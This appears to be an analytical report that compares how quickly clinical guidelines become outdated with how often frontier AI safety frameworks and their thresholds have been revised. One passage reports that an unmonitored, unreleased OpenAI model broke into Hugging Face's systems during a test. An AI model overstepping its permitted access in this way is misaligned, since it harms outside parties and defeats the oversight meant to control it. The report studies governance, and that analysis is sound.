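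Alonso-Coello, Martínez García and colleagues (2011) surveyed guideline bodies around the world in *The updating of clinical practice guidelines*. Of the 36 that updated their guidelines, 22 checked them at three to five years and 11 sooner, but only 19 had a formal procedure for deciding that a guideline was out of date.

Two months before the rule appeared, Shekelle, Eccles and colleagues (2001) warned in *When Should Clinical Guidelines Be Updated?* that fixed review dates could waste money in slow-moving fields and come too late in fast-moving ones. Alderson's team later estimated that if NICE reviewed every guideline at three years, about 14% would need updating and the other reviews would change nothing. They suggested longer intervals, with a way for outsiders to request an earlier review.

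By 2014 NICE had suspended its three-year reviews and was trying quick checks two, six and ten years after publication, with full checks at four and eight years. *Processes for updating guidelines* (Cardwell, Quigley and colleagues, 2026) lists five years as the stated interval at NICE, the American College of Physicians and the US Preventive Services Task Force. Ireland's national committee still advises three years.

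### Systematic reviews

The systematic reviews behind a guideline can fail first. Shojania and colleagues followed 100 of them, published between 1995 and 2005, for *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007). Each covered a drug, device or procedure and drew only on controlled trials. The team looked for two kinds of signal that a review needed updating:

- **Numerical:** adding the new trials made a result gain or lose statistical significance, or changed the size of an effect by at least half. The result had to concern deaths or one of the review's main outcomes.
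- **Clinical:** new research described the treatment's effectiveness very differently, revealed a harm, or added a caveat that would affect doctors' decisions.

A signal appeared for 57 of the 100 reviews, and the median time without one was 5.5 years. This median is close to the figure for guidelines, but the early years differ considerably. New evidence had made 7% of the reviews out of date by the day they were published, 15% within a year and 23% within two years. A constant rate with the same median would give 12% within a year and 22% within two, so the reviews went out of date at a fairly steady rate from the start.

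Part of the difference comes from the starting date used. When time is counted from the end of the literature search instead of from publication, only 4% of the reviews had a signal within one year and 11% within two. So the reviews also had an early period with few signals, but much of it passed before publication.

A clinical guideline published this year may describe the evidence of two years ago. *Up‐to‐dateness of German patient versions of clinical practice guidelines and potential influencing factors* found a median of 25 months between the literature search and publication, and a gap of 56 months for one guideline.

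### Single recommendations

A Spanish team followed 113 recommendations from four national guidelines, on depression, prostate cancer, stroke and childhood obesity, and found that about a fifth were out of date within three years. The researchers reran the literature searches and retrieved 39,136 references. Two clinicians and a specialist in guideline methods then judged which of the relevant studies could prompt an update. A recommendation counted as out of date from the day the first such study appeared.

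One year after the original search, 92% of the recommendations were still valid, falling to 85.7% after two years, 81.3% after three and 77.8% after four. Of the recommendations still valid at the start of each year, about 8% went out of date in the first year, 7% in the second, 5% in the third and 4% in the fourth. This declining rate is the reverse of the pattern for whole guidelines. The weakest recommendations may go out of date first, but since only 25 went out of date, the decline could also be chance.

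If 8% of recommendations can fail in a year, it may seem odd that 90% of whole guidelines were still valid after 3.6 years. The explanation is that a guideline can contain several outdated recommendations before anyone calls the whole thing out of date. The Spanish team sampled about 28 recommendations per guideline. Suppose that each has a 92% chance of lasting a year and that they fail independently. The chance that all 28 last the year is 0.92^28, or about 10%. The chance that the guideline survives rises steeply if it takes more failures to condemn it:

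| Failures that make the guideline out of date | Chance that it lasts one year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 61% |
| 4 | 82% |
| 5 | 93% |

So even if its recommendations age at the same speed, a guideline's chance of lasting a year could be close to zero or close to 100%, depending on the rule used to judge it. Under the strictest rule, longer guidelines go out of date sooner. The four Spanish guidelines had 249 recommendations in total, or about 62 each, and the chance that 62 recommendations would all last a year is less than 1%.

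Recommendations on the same disease are unlikely to go out of date independently, because one large trial may change several at once. This clustering means more guidelines finish the year with no outdated recommendations, so the 10% estimate for that share is probably too low.

*Efficiency of pragmatic search strategies to update clinical guidelines recommendations* reports 25 outdated recommendations across four guidelines: three on depression, eight on childhood obesity, seven on prostate cancer and seven on stroke. If one outdated recommendation makes a guideline out of date, all four were out of date within about five years of their original searches. With a threshold of five, the depression guideline was still current.

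Medicine has no agreed number of recommendations that must be wrong before a whole guideline needs updating. In a 2012 article, Shekelle and his co-authors considered this question for a heart-failure guideline with 37 recommendations. They thought a majority would clearly be enough, but a single one could be too if it mattered enough. They called the judgement "inherently subjective".

### What counts as a failure

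The choice of definition matters just as much for a single recommendation or topic. Several teams applied both a looser and a stricter measure to the same documents and got very different results.

The Ontario figures in the table come from a cancer guideline study that Oxman and colleagues summarised. The stroke figures come from *How frequently should “living” guidelines be updated?*, which covers Australia's stroke guidelines since they moved to continual updating in 2017.

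| Documents | Looser measure | Stricter measure |
|---|---|---|
| 17 US guidelines | Needed some update: 13 (76%) | Needed a major update: 7 (41%) |
| 20 Ontario cancer guidelines, over one year | New evidence appeared: 17 (85%) | Recommendations changed: 6 (30%) |
| 44 topics in the Australian stroke guidelines | New studies joined the evidence summary: 40 (91%) | Recommendations changed: 8 (18%), with 6 more under revision |
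| 113 Spanish recommendations, over about four years | A study appeared that could prompt an update: 25 (22%) | The advice changed direction: 1 (under 1%) |

The last row shows that "outdated" can describe both small and large changes. Most of the Spanish studies that counted as a reason for updating changed how confident doctors could be in the advice. Only one recommendation, on drug treatment for depression, was reversed. A patient whose doctor followed the old guidelines would usually have received the same treatment.

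Similarly, *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results of Cochrane Pregnancy and Childbirth Reviews* reports that only 3% to 9% of updates to systematic reviews by Cochrane, an international network, led to different results or conclusions. That is much lower than the share of reviews with a signal in Shojania's study, probably in part because Cochrane had a policy of updating its reviews every two years, and teams working to a schedule update many reviews that are not out of date.

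Experts can also disagree when they use the same definition. In the Spanish study, the clinicians and the methods specialist agreed only slightly more often than chance about which studies were important enough to prompt an update, and had to settle their disagreements in online meetings. A different panel could have produced a noticeably different survival curve from the same literature.

### Strength of evidence

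Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) tested whether advice based on good trials lasts longer than advice based on opinion, using American heart guidelines. They took 619 recommendations from 11 guidelines, all of the strongest class (treatments that doctors should give), and looked for each one in the next edition. The new editions kept 80%, weakened or reversed 9% and left out 11%.

Panels kept 90.5% of recommendations based on several randomised trials, 81.0% of those based on a single trial or observational data, and 73.7% of those based on opinion. Some of this gap could reflect differences between guidelines, because a panel that relies more on opinion might also rewrite more freely. After the researchers adjusted for this, the odds of a recommendation being weakened, reversed or dropped were still about three times as high for opinion as for several trials. They were about three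 and a half times as high for a single trial or observational data, so recommendations in that group were not clearly more durable than those based on opinion.

Individual guidelines varied even more. One kept 94% of its recommendations and another kept only 15%, although the 15% figure has a confidence interval of 2% to 45% and probably comes from about a dozen recommendations.

Neuman's team measured what panels did with their recommendations, which doesn't always show whether those recommendations were out of date. A panel may keep a recommendation because it never looked at it again, or drop one because another guideline now covers the subject.

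McFarlane and colleagues followed 1,182 recommendations from 26 NICE living guidelines on COVID-19 between March 2020 and August 2022. Recommendations based on numerical evidence, such as trials, had a median lifetime of 321 days, compared with 739 days for those based on the committee's consensus. The median for the whole set was also 739 days. Recommendations on drugs had a median lifetime of 335 days, compared with 775 days for other kinds of treatment.

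McFarlane's team counted a recommendation as ended whenever NICE updated or withdrew it, however small the change. By that measure, recommendations ended at a rate of about 0.57 per year, roughly nine times the average in the Spanish study. But more than half of them concerned how to organise services during the pandemic, and NICE commonly withdrew these. For treatments other than drugs, the median and upper quartile lifetimes were both 775 days, which suggests that NICE ended a large batch at once. The 739-day median may reflect the end of the emergency as much as new evidence.

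The 321-day figure for advice based on numerical evidence is more informative, although that group had only 60 recommendations. COVID-19 was a new disease with no existing research, so more trials soon followed the first ones. Neuman's durable recommendations rested on several trials, whereas McFarlane's category does not separate advice based on one early trial from advice based on many. The two results are compatible if advice lasts when many studies already agree, or when nobody is studying the question.

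Advice based on a panel's experience can be wrong for years without anyone noticing. In the Spanish sample, 51 of the 113 recommendations were "good practice points", which rest on such experience. New evidence made 9 of them (18%) out of date, compared with 16 of the other 62 (26%). The lower rate may not mean that good practice points last longer, because the team searched only for randomised trials and systematic reviews, and researchers may seldom run trials on this kind of advice.

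### Speed of research

The pace of research is a more consistent predictor than the strength of evidence. In Shojania's sample, a review of a cardiovascular topic was about 2.7 times as likely as other reviews to go out of date at any given age. Reviews whose original trials disagreed were about twice as likely to go out of date, which makes sense because a new trial can more easily change an unsettled result. *Systematic online living evidence summaries* cites an estimate that the median review in fields with a high rate of publication stays current for just under three years.

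In the Spanish study, 18 of the 25 outdated recommendations had an above-average number of new studies. But the survival curves for topics with many and few new studies did not differ clearly, so the link between new research and outdated recommendations is weaker than it looks from that count. Neither the disease nor the official strength of a recommendation predicted whether it would become outdated.

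New studies make a guideline more likely to go out of date, but many of them confirm what it already advises. The Australian stroke team kept adding studies to nearly every topic, yet left its recommendations unchanged in almost two thirds of those topics.

### How long guidelines actually waited

Medicine updates its guidelines much less promptly than its rules require. By May 2013 NICE had updated 21 of its 166 current guidelines. *Updated recommendations* (Martínez García, McFarlane and colleagues, 2014) examined nine of the updated guidelines and found a median of 7.2 years between editions (range 4.3 to 9.0). That is more than two years longer than the median lifetime NICE's own staff had estimated. The 7.2-year median also excludes guidelines not yet updated, although many of those were still new.

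When NICE produced new versions of the nine original guidelines, it did not formally review the evidence behind 783 of their 1,106 recommendations (71%). A version dated 2012 could therefore still contain a judgement made in 2004.

NICE also often failed to tell readers what had changed. It amended, deleted or replaced 296 of the original recommendations, but recorded the change in only 167 cases (56%) and explained it in 81 (27%). In Zhu's study of AI frameworks, companies at least mentioned the subject of 70% of their material changes. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because NICE's includes small changes of wording, which Zhu left out, but AI companies do not look unusually careless beside a respected public body.

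Other bodies have waited longer. *Finding a needle in a haystack*, a 2024 search for guidelines on the psychological care of cancer patients, excluded more guidelines for going ten years without an update than for any other reason. *Analysis of the Status of Chinese clinical practice guidelines development* found that only a few of the Chinese guidelines written between 1997 and 2007 had ever been revised, though the newest were barely a year old at the time of the search.

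Money is part of the explanation, but Shekelle thought attitudes also had to change. The American College of Cardiology's *Study Assesses Strength of Clinical Practice Guidelines Over Time* quotes his editorial on Neuman's study, in which he urged guideline bodies to treat keeping existing guidelines current as an important goal in itself.

### What could carry over to other fields

The median lifetime of five years for clinical guidelines reflects how long it takes to recruit patients, run trials and publish the results, so it is no reason to expect an AI safety framework to last as long. The patterns behind the lifetimes are more likely to apply outside medicine.

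The effect of research speed is the safest finding to apply to AI governance, because it depends only on faster research producing more findings that could contradict old advice. Within one framework, a rule on how to test a model's hacking skills should therefore go out of date faster than a rule on who signs off the results. A single review interval for both will be too long for the testing rule or needlessly short for the sign-off rule.

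The more provisions a document has, the sooner at least one of them is likely to go out of date, even if most remain current. A company could therefore truthfully describe its framework as broadly sound while several of its provisions were out of date. Anyone measuring how long AI governance documents last should track each provision separately, and decide beforehand which ones are important enough that the whole document counts as out of date if any one of them does.

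Findings about strength of evidence are harder to apply to AI governance. Neuman's results suggest rechecking provisions that rest on judgement, as many capability thresholds largely do, sooner than those backed by several independent studies. But good practice points looked durable in Spain partly because the researchers looked only for the kind of study that seldom tests them. Similarly, a capability threshold may go unchanged for three years because it is right or because nobody has found a way to test it.

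## How fast AI governance documents have gone out of date

No frontier safety framework has existed for as long as the median clinical guideline stays up to date. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, a little over three years ago.

Zhu recorded the date of every public version of the twelve frameworks up to September 2026. The table shows the number of days between consecutive labelled versions.

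| Developer | First version | Days each replaced version lasted | Latest version found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | 392, 167, 44, 286, 37, 27, 27, 43 | 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | 484 | 15 April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | 263, 230, 207 | 17 April 2026 |
| Naver | 17 June 2024 | 750 | 7 July 2026 |
| Magic | 2 July 2024 | None replaced | The first |
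| Meta | 3 February 2025 | 428 | 7 April 2026 |
| G42 | 6 February 2025 | None replaced | The first |
| Microsoft | 8 February 2025 | 358 | February 2026 |
| Amazon | 9 February 2025 | None replaced | The first |
| xAI | 10 February 2025 | 10, 181, 132, 182 | 30 June 2026 |
| Cohere | 11 February 2025 | None replaced | The first |
| NVIDIA | 17 February 2025 | None replaced | The first |

By early December 2026, Anthropic's version 3.4 had been current for about 150 days, longer than any of the four versions before it. Google DeepMind's updates have been the most regular, with each gap a few weeks shorter than the last. The Microsoft figure is approximate because the company dated its second version only "February 2026", and Zhu's list uses the first of the month.

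Seven of the twelve companies published their first framework in the same two weeks of February 2025, around an international AI summit in Paris. Companies had promised at the previous summit, in Seoul, to have frameworks ready by then. Four of the seven have not revised theirs since, perhaps because the documents were sound or because the companies stopped working on them once they had met the deadline.

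### A survival curve for first versions

The survival curve below is a new calculation from these dates, since Zhu did not calculate one. It uses the Kaplan–Meier method on the twelve first versions, with the five unrevised ones treated as censored in early September 2026.

| Age in days | What happened | Share not yet revised |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | xAI revised | 11/12 = 92% |
| 263 | Google DeepMind revised | 83% |
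| 358 | Microsoft revised | 75% |
| 392 | Anthropic revised | 67% |
| 428 | Meta revised | 58% |
| 484 | OpenAI revised | 50% |
| 563–574 | NVIDIA, Cohere, Amazon and G42 leave the count | 50% |
| 750 | Naver revised | 50% × 1/2 = 25% |

The estimated share of documents still unrevised falls below 90% at 263 days and reaches half at 484 days, or about 16 months. These estimates are imprecise because the sample has only twelve documents. The 95% confidence interval for the share unrevised at 484 days runs from about 21% to 79%, and the final drop to 25% depends on Naver alone.

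The curve measures when companies published a new version, which may be long after the old one went out of date, or unrelated to whether it had. A few reasonable changes to the definition show how much this matters.

| What ends a first version | Falls below 90% | Reaches half |
|---|---|---|
| A new labelled version | 263 days | 484 days |
| The same, plus Meta's unlabelled edit | 53 days | 484 days |
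| The same, plus Meta's edit and Magic's replaced test scores | 18 days | 392 days |
| A new labelled version, ignoring xAI's ten-day redraft | 358 days | 750 days |
| A new labelled version, assuming the five unrevised frameworks were out of date after a year | 263 days | 365 days |

By 28 March 2025, 53 days after publication, Meta had replaced its document with one that had the same version number but narrower commitments. The original covered models that matched or exceeded the abilities of the leading ones, while the new text covered only those that exceeded them. Someone who relied on version numbers would have thought the original text had lasted 428 days.

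The median depends heavily on whether xAI's second draft counts as a revision. The company published its first draft on 10 February 2025 and the second ten days later, with one material change among 42 commitments. If the second draft was only tidying up, and the first leaves the count at ten days without being treated as revised, then six of the remaining eleven documents are still unrevised at 484 days. The median then becomes 750 days, when Naver revised its document.

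The last row is a guess, because nobody has examined the unrevised frameworks the way Shekelle's team examined American guidelines. But all five predate California's Senate Bill 53, so at least some probably leave out things a company would now include.

Later versions have not lasted as long as first versions. The same method gives a median of 182 days before replacement for the nineteen later versions, but that figure reflects a few companies' habits, since seven of the twelve replaced so far were Anthropic's.

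### OpenAI's framework

A framework can be out of date for some time before its company replaces it. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because frontier models had outgrown it. The second version was then 490 days old, six days older than the first had been when OpenAI replaced it. Under the survival method, the second version would still count as a success.

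OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the announcement. The company had early evidence that Astra, a model in development, might meet the framework's "Critical" threshold for hacking. During a test, another unreleased model had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

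Constantin also reports that most of the framework dates from December 2023. That is hard to reconcile with Zhu's data, in which OpenAI materially changed 32 of the 41 original commitments in its April 2025 revision. But the basic design does date from 2023, and OpenAI pointed out that it first published the framework well before models approached these levels of ability.

Part of the old text still worked. Two weeks after announcing the rewrite, OpenAI used the existing hacking threshold to classify Astra as its first "Critical" model, according to its *Path to Astra*. The rules on training and testing were probably the weak part, because OpenAI responded by requiring monitoring of every reinforcement learning run on its most capable models, which uses about 20% more computing.

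### Single commitments

Because one document can contain both current and outdated provisions, the Spanish researchers tracked individual recommendations. Zhu's data allow a rough version of this analysis for AI. Across the twelve pairs of versions Zhu compared, companies materially changed 306 of about 540 existing commitments, or 57%. Microsoft left 27 of its 40 commitments alone, while Anthropic left 9 of 69 alone in its 2026 rewrite and Naver left 2 of 17.

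Counting each of those 540 commitments for as long as its version lasted gives a total of about 420 years, and a rate of about 0.72 changes per commitment per year. In medicine, the Spanish recommendations went out of date at a rate of about 0.06 per year, and NICE changed or withdrew its COVID-19 recommendations at a rate of about 0.57 per year.

The rate of 0.72 is too high because it includes only versions that a company later replaced. If the five unrevised frameworks have about 40 commitments each (a guess based on the size of the others), including them lowers the rate to about 0.4. Either way, companies have changed their safety commitments roughly as fast as NICE changed its pandemic advice, and several times faster than new evidence made ordinary Spanish recommendations out of date. But Zhu counted every material change, including promises that a company loosened for its own convenience,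 so commitments must have become wrong at a lower rate.

Evidence from medicine also suggests that rules on how to test a model should go out of date faster than rules on who signs off the results, but the raw counts do not show this. Including new commitments, Zhu found 86 material changes to governance commitments, 69 to triggers and thresholds, and 65 to test methods. The study does not say how many commitments of each kind existed at the start, so these counts cannot be turned into rates. Companies also rearrange their committees for reasons that have little to do with AI, which may explain some of the governance changes.

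### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

In October 2024, Anthropic added a threshold for AI that can do AI research, and it has rewritten that threshold four times since.

| In force from | The threshold, in short | Days it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, or cause a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, defined as two years of average progress in one | 167 |
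| March 2025 | The same two abilities, as separate thresholds | 330 |
| February 2026 | A model could deliver in one year what took two at the 2018–2024 pace | 37 |
| April 2026 | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles compared with the rate expected without AI's help | 97 |
| July 2026 | As in April, but progress must also be double the fastest sustained rate seen before AI helped much | Current in December 2026 |

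Anthropic put both abilities in one threshold in version 2.0 of its policy and separated them in 2025. It based its definition of "dramatic" on an estimate of normal progress. It multiplied the 11.8-fold yearly gain from more computing and better algorithms by about 3 to account for improvements made after training. The result was about 35-fold a year, so two years of progress in one would be 35², which the company rounded to 1,000-fold.

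The factor of 3 was an informal estimate, and squaring magnifies any error in it, so the threshold was less exact than it looked. If improvements after training were worth 2-fold instead, normal progress would be about 24-fold a year and the threshold would fall by nearly half, to about 550-fold.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the 1,000-fold figure and kept the comparison with 2018–2024. Readers found that wording ambiguous, and five weeks later Anthropic replaced it with a longer test. The new test compares progress with how fast AI would be advancing if AI were not helping, instead of with a fixed historical period.

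That created a new problem, because the April wording could have counted a steady trend as a dramatic acceleration. Suppose AI had been improving ninefold a year but would have slowed to threefold without help from AI. If AI's help kept progress at ninefold, that would count as doubling the rate, because two years at threefold also gives ninefold. Anthropic fixed this in July by adding the comparison with the fastest earlier rate, measured over at least three generations of models. In this example, progress would now have to reach 81-fold a year to count.

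The February and April wordings lasted 37 and 97 days because the idea is hard to define. Readers and staff found faults that had been there from the start, and no new model made the wordings wrong. By contrast, the earlier test, based on tasks of two to eight hours, worked until a model got good enough to pass it.

Anthropic also had to correct its separate compliance framework. It revised the framework's matching threshold on 8 June, about two months after the April rewrite, and again on 24 July, 16 days after the July rewrite. The company's two documents probably defined the same danger differently for most of April and May 2026.

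### Numbers that disappeared

Other companies have removed awkward numbers. In September 2025 Google DeepMind took the "2x" and the years 2020–2024 out of its threshold for models that speed up AI development, leaving only a comparison with "historical rates". It also dropped the wording covering models that *could* cause the acceleration, so the new text applies only once the acceleration has happened.

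"Historical rates" will never look out of date the way "2020–2024" eventually would, but the phrase gets weaker over time. If AI progress speeds up gradually, each fast year becomes part of the history, and the next one looks less unusual.

The December 2025 version of xAI's framework had an unusually concrete release rule. A model needed "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2" on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure. Six months later, xAI replaced the rule with a statement that it applies "systemic risk acceptance criteria" to each risk, "incorporating a margin of security".

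The old rule was lenient, since a model that lied in 49% of cases would have passed, but outsiders could check it by running the benchmark. They cannot check the new rule because xAI left out the criteria. The company published no explanation for the change, so outsiders cannot tell whether the benchmark had become too easy, a model was at risk of failing it, or lawyers wanted language closer to the EU Code.

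Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models, tied its 2024 policy to a score of 50% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. To show why it chose 50%, it listed the scores of other companies' models. Within 18 days it had replaced those scores with results from newer models on problems from a different period, but it kept the 50% trigger. LiveCodeBench's makers keep adding new problems, so 50% can be easier or harder to reach depending on which months' problems a company uses.

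In all of these examples the numbers went out of date first, partly because numbers about AI models age quickly and partly because it is easier to notice when they are wrong. If a company writes "50%" and a model scores 60%, the error is obvious, but no test result can contradict a promise of "appropriate" safeguards. A framework written entirely in general terms might survive for ten years because nothing in it could be shown to be false. Long survival is therefore a poor sign of quality unless the text also commits the company to something specific.

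Some general wording does have consequences, though. Since October 2024 Anthropic has had a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company has since removed radiological and nuclear weapons and limited the threshold to weapons that could cause a catastrophe, but it has kept the core of the wording in every rewrite. Anthropic adopted stronger protections in May 2025 because of this threshold. The threshold contains no number, but it describes a kind of person and what a model could help them do, which testers can study with an experiment.

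Numbers can also last when they refer to something fixed. Anthropic's 2025 policy measured the danger from a model by comparing attackers who used it with attackers who had only the online resources of 2023. The company chose that date so that the baseline would not rise as AI improved. It acknowledged that the comparison was hard to make in practice, but its July 2026 policy still uses the best models of 2023 as a reference point in its threshold for new kinds of weapon.

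### One law and one voluntary standard

Laws last longer, but parts of them can go out of date before they are passed. When the European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, the draft had no rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, legislators had to add a chapter on these models before the Act came into force on 1 August 2024.

The timetable failed next. Most rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards that companies were supposed to be able to rely on by then were late. In November 2025, 475 days after the Act came into force, the Commission proposed postponing the rules to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Even if a law's duties are right, its timetable can fail when it depends on other documents that are not ready.

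The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. This threshold is likely to go out of date, but legislators gave the Commission the power to change it without a new law.

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. In July 2024 it published a separate profile for generative AI and left the main text unchanged. The main text could stay the same because it describes how organisations should govern, map, measure and manage their risks, and sets no thresholds for models. This general wording makes the framework durable but also weak, since an organisation can follow it and still reach almost any conclusion about a particular system.

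A change of government can also end a document. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, required developers of the largest models to report safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it 448 days later, on the first day of his new term. In July 2025 his administration also recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework. A survival curve for government documents would count the revoked order as a failure, although a change of president is weak evidence that its testing rules no longer made sense.

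### Why AI documents may age faster than clinical guidelines

The fairest comparison with medicine uses only documents that have been replaced. The nine NICE guidelines in the earlier study had a median of 7.2 years between editions. The seven first frameworks that companies have replaced lasted a median of 392 days, about a seventh as long.

Much of this gap probably exists because AI changes so quickly. Strokes are much the same as they were ten years ago, so a stroke guideline goes out of date when doctors learn something new. AI frameworks go out of date both when researchers learn something and when companies build a different kind of model. The closest medical equivalent is COVID-19, where the virus, the drugs and the evidence were changing at once, and NICE's advice on drugs had a median lifetime of less than a year.

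Evidence also arrives faster, because a developer can run a set of tests on a new model in days or weeks, while a clinical trial takes far longer. In principle, a company can find out on the day the scores come in that its threshold no longer works.

A third explanation is inexperience. Guideline panels work from established handbooks, and many are updating an earlier edition. Nobody had written a frontier safety framework before 2023, and the 2026 rewrites of Anthropic's research threshold corrected the sort of faults common in first attempts. If inexperience explains much of the gap, frameworks should start to last longer as their authors improve. The long life of Anthropic's version 3.4 fits this, but one version is weak evidence.

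The dates are not enough to tell these explanations apart. Nor are they enough to determine how much of the gap is real, because the two fields revise documents for different reasons. NICE often left guidelines in place because it lacked the time and money to review them, so they seem to have stayed current for longer than they did. AI companies can rewrite a framework whenever their leaders want to, even when nothing in it is wrong.

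Another problem is that replacements became more frequent in 2026. Of the nineteen in Zhu's record, ten came between February and early July 2026, and the other nine were spread over the previous two and a quarter years. A curve based on age mixes documents that were mostly in force in 2024 with documents that were mostly in force in 2026. If companies revised more in 2026 because AI was improving faster, 484 days is too long a forecast for a framework published today, but it may be too short if they were mostly adapting to new laws. New laws probably explain at least a few of the dates, since xAI published a retitled framework two days before Senate Bill 53 took effect and Microsoft cited regulation in its changelog a few weeks later.

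## How medicine detects that a guideline needs updating

Revision dates rarely show when a document stopped being correct, so someone has to look for new evidence and judge whether it matters. Medical researchers have developed faster, cheaper ways to do this than repeating a guideline's original research at every check. They designed most of these methods for systematic reviews, but the same steps work for a single recommendation.

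### A short search and a survey

When Paul Shekelle's team assessed 17 American guidelines in 2001, it searched leading general and specialist journals for reviews, editorials and commentaries rather than for every new study, according to *Efficiency of pragmatic search strategies to update clinical guidelines recommendations*. Important studies usually attract comment, so searching these articles helps identify them. The team also asked experts, including members of the original panels, whether they knew of evidence that would change the advice.

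Oxman and colleagues describe a test of this shortcut in which Gartlehner's team ran both a limited search and a full one on six topics in American advice on preventive care. The limited search found fewer eligible studies, but members of the body that issued the advice rated none of the studies it missed as important to the decision. Asking experts did not help, although Shekelle's team had found it useful.

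### The Ottawa method

Before studying how quickly 100 systematic reviews went out of date, researchers at the University of Ottawa defined which signals would count as a reason to update one. *Definitions and Criteria for Signals for Updating Systematic Reviews* (Shojania, Sampson and colleagues, 2007) divides these signals into three groups.

| Group | Signal | What the team has to find |
|---|---|---|
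| Potentially invalidating | Opposing findings | A strong new source describes the treatment in opposite terms |
| | Substantial harm | The risks now outweigh the benefits |
| | Superior new treatment | Doctors would prefer another treatment in most settings |
| Major change | Different effectiveness | The benefit looks larger or smaller, but not opposite |
| | Wider use | The treatment also helps another group of patients |
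| | Important caveat | It works only for some patients, or only if doctors give it in a certain way |
| | Opposing findings, weaker source | As in the first row, but from a less authoritative study |
| Numerical | Statistical significance | Adding the new trials makes a result gain or lose significance |
| | Size of effect | Adding them changes the effect by at least half |

A potentially invalidating signal means that doctors should stop acting on the review and its publisher would want to retract it until somebody updates it. After a major change, the old conclusion still stands, but doctors may need to decide differently for some patients.

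Strong sources of evidence that a guideline needs updating include new guidelines, textbooks, combined analyses that add a new trial, and "pivotal" trials. A trial is pivotal if it has at least three times as many patients as the largest earlier trial or appears in one of five leading general medical journals.

The team rates each conclusion on a five-point scale: definitely effective, probably or possibly effective, uncertain, probably or possibly ineffective, and definitely ineffective. A move of two positions counts as "opposite", and a move of one counts as a major change. A treatment that goes from "uncertain" to "definitely effective" therefore triggers the strongest kind of signal, even though no one had concluded that it didn't work.

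For the numerical signals, suppose a drug cut deaths by 30% in the original review but by only 10% once the team adds the new trials. The effect is now a third of its old size, so the review needs attention. The team ignores a change in significance if both results are borderline, for example if the p-value moves from 0.041 to 0.059, because tiny differences in the data would otherwise keep triggering the signal.

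Statistical methods alone are still an unreliable way to tell when a review is out of date. In *A Comparison of Statistical Methods for Identifying Out-of-Date Systematic Reviews*, the Ottawa numerical signals flagged 34 reviews (43% of the sample), nearly all because the size of an effect had changed. Two other methods agreed with the Ottawa signals only slightly more often than expected by chance. All three methods flagged only one review in common, and a fourth method flagged none.

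### The RAND method

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed a method that gives more weight to expert opinion. Shekelle, Motala and colleagues (2014), in *Assessment of a method to detect signals for updating systematic reviews*, describe how it works. One reviewer repeats the original search in five general medical journals and the four to six specialist journals that the original review cited most. Meanwhile the team sends experts a list of the review's conclusions and asks whether each is still valid. It then rates every conclusion:

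- **Still valid:** the search found nothing that conflicts with the conclusion, and every expert who replied agrees with it.
- **Possibly out of date:** some new evidence might change the conclusion, or a minority of the experts think so.
- **Probably out of date:** there is substantial new evidence, or a majority of the experts think so.
- **Out of date:** the evidence is plain even from a short search, for example because a drug has left the market.

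*A surveillance system to assess the need for updating systematic reviews* (Ahmadzai, Newberry and colleagues, 2013) reports that the Ottawa and RAND methods gave similar results in a formal comparison. The agreement is reassuring because one method relies mainly on written criteria and the other partly on opinion. But both search only part of the literature, so they could miss the same studies.

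### Checking 24 reviews

Ahmadzai's team combined the two methods in a surveillance programme for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Between June 2011 and November 2012 it checked 24 reviews, following the same steps for each:

1. Repeat the original search in about ten journals, starting six months before the old search ended in case some studies had appeared late.
2. Apply the Ottawa criteria to the new evidence on each conclusion.
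3. Ask experts whether each conclusion is still valid.
4. Look for safety alerts from the American, British and Canadian regulators.
5. Rate each conclusion on the RAND scale, then give the whole review a low, medium or high priority for updating.

In the last step, the team used its judgement to set each review's priority. A single outdated conclusion could make a review high priority if it might lead doctors to harm patients. The team rated two reviews as high priority, five as medium and 17 as low.

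Older reviews and those with more new studies tended to have higher priority for updating, but no cut-off for age or number of studies separated the priority groups. A review on depression after brain injury had 29 relevant new studies, and all 15 of its conclusions were still up to date. A review of drugs that reduce the risk of breast cancer had only three new studies but was medium priority. Many new studies were small and agreed with the old conclusions, whereas one large trial on prostate cancer was enough to make a review high priority.

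Safety alerts applied to nine of the reviews but changed the priority of only one. The median response rate among experts was 35% in the first round and 71% in the second, but the second round left out people who had not replied to the first.

The second round covered ten reviews about six months after their first check. Only eight of their 265 conclusions had changed rating, and one review had moved from low to medium priority. The team concluded that a yearly check would be more efficient.

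### How often the warnings were right

To fairly test a method for detecting outdated documents, researchers also have to update the documents it rates as current. They seldom do this, because nobody wants to pay for an update that looks unnecessary. But the American agency happened to commission full updates of nine reviews that RAND had rated in 2009, including two rated low priority for updating. Shekelle and his co-authors used these updates to check 127 predictions about individual conclusions.

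| RAND's rating in 2009 | Conclusions | Good match with the full update | Fair match | Poor match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still valid | 85 | 83 | 1 | 1 |
| Possibly out of date | 27 | 11 | 16 | 0 |
| Probably out of date | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Out of date | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The method was very good at identifying conclusions that did not need updating. Its warnings were less reliable. The team raised some doubt about 42 conclusions, and the full updates clearly confirmed that doubt for only 22. Most of the others were in the "possibly" group, where the new evidence was too weak to change the conclusion.

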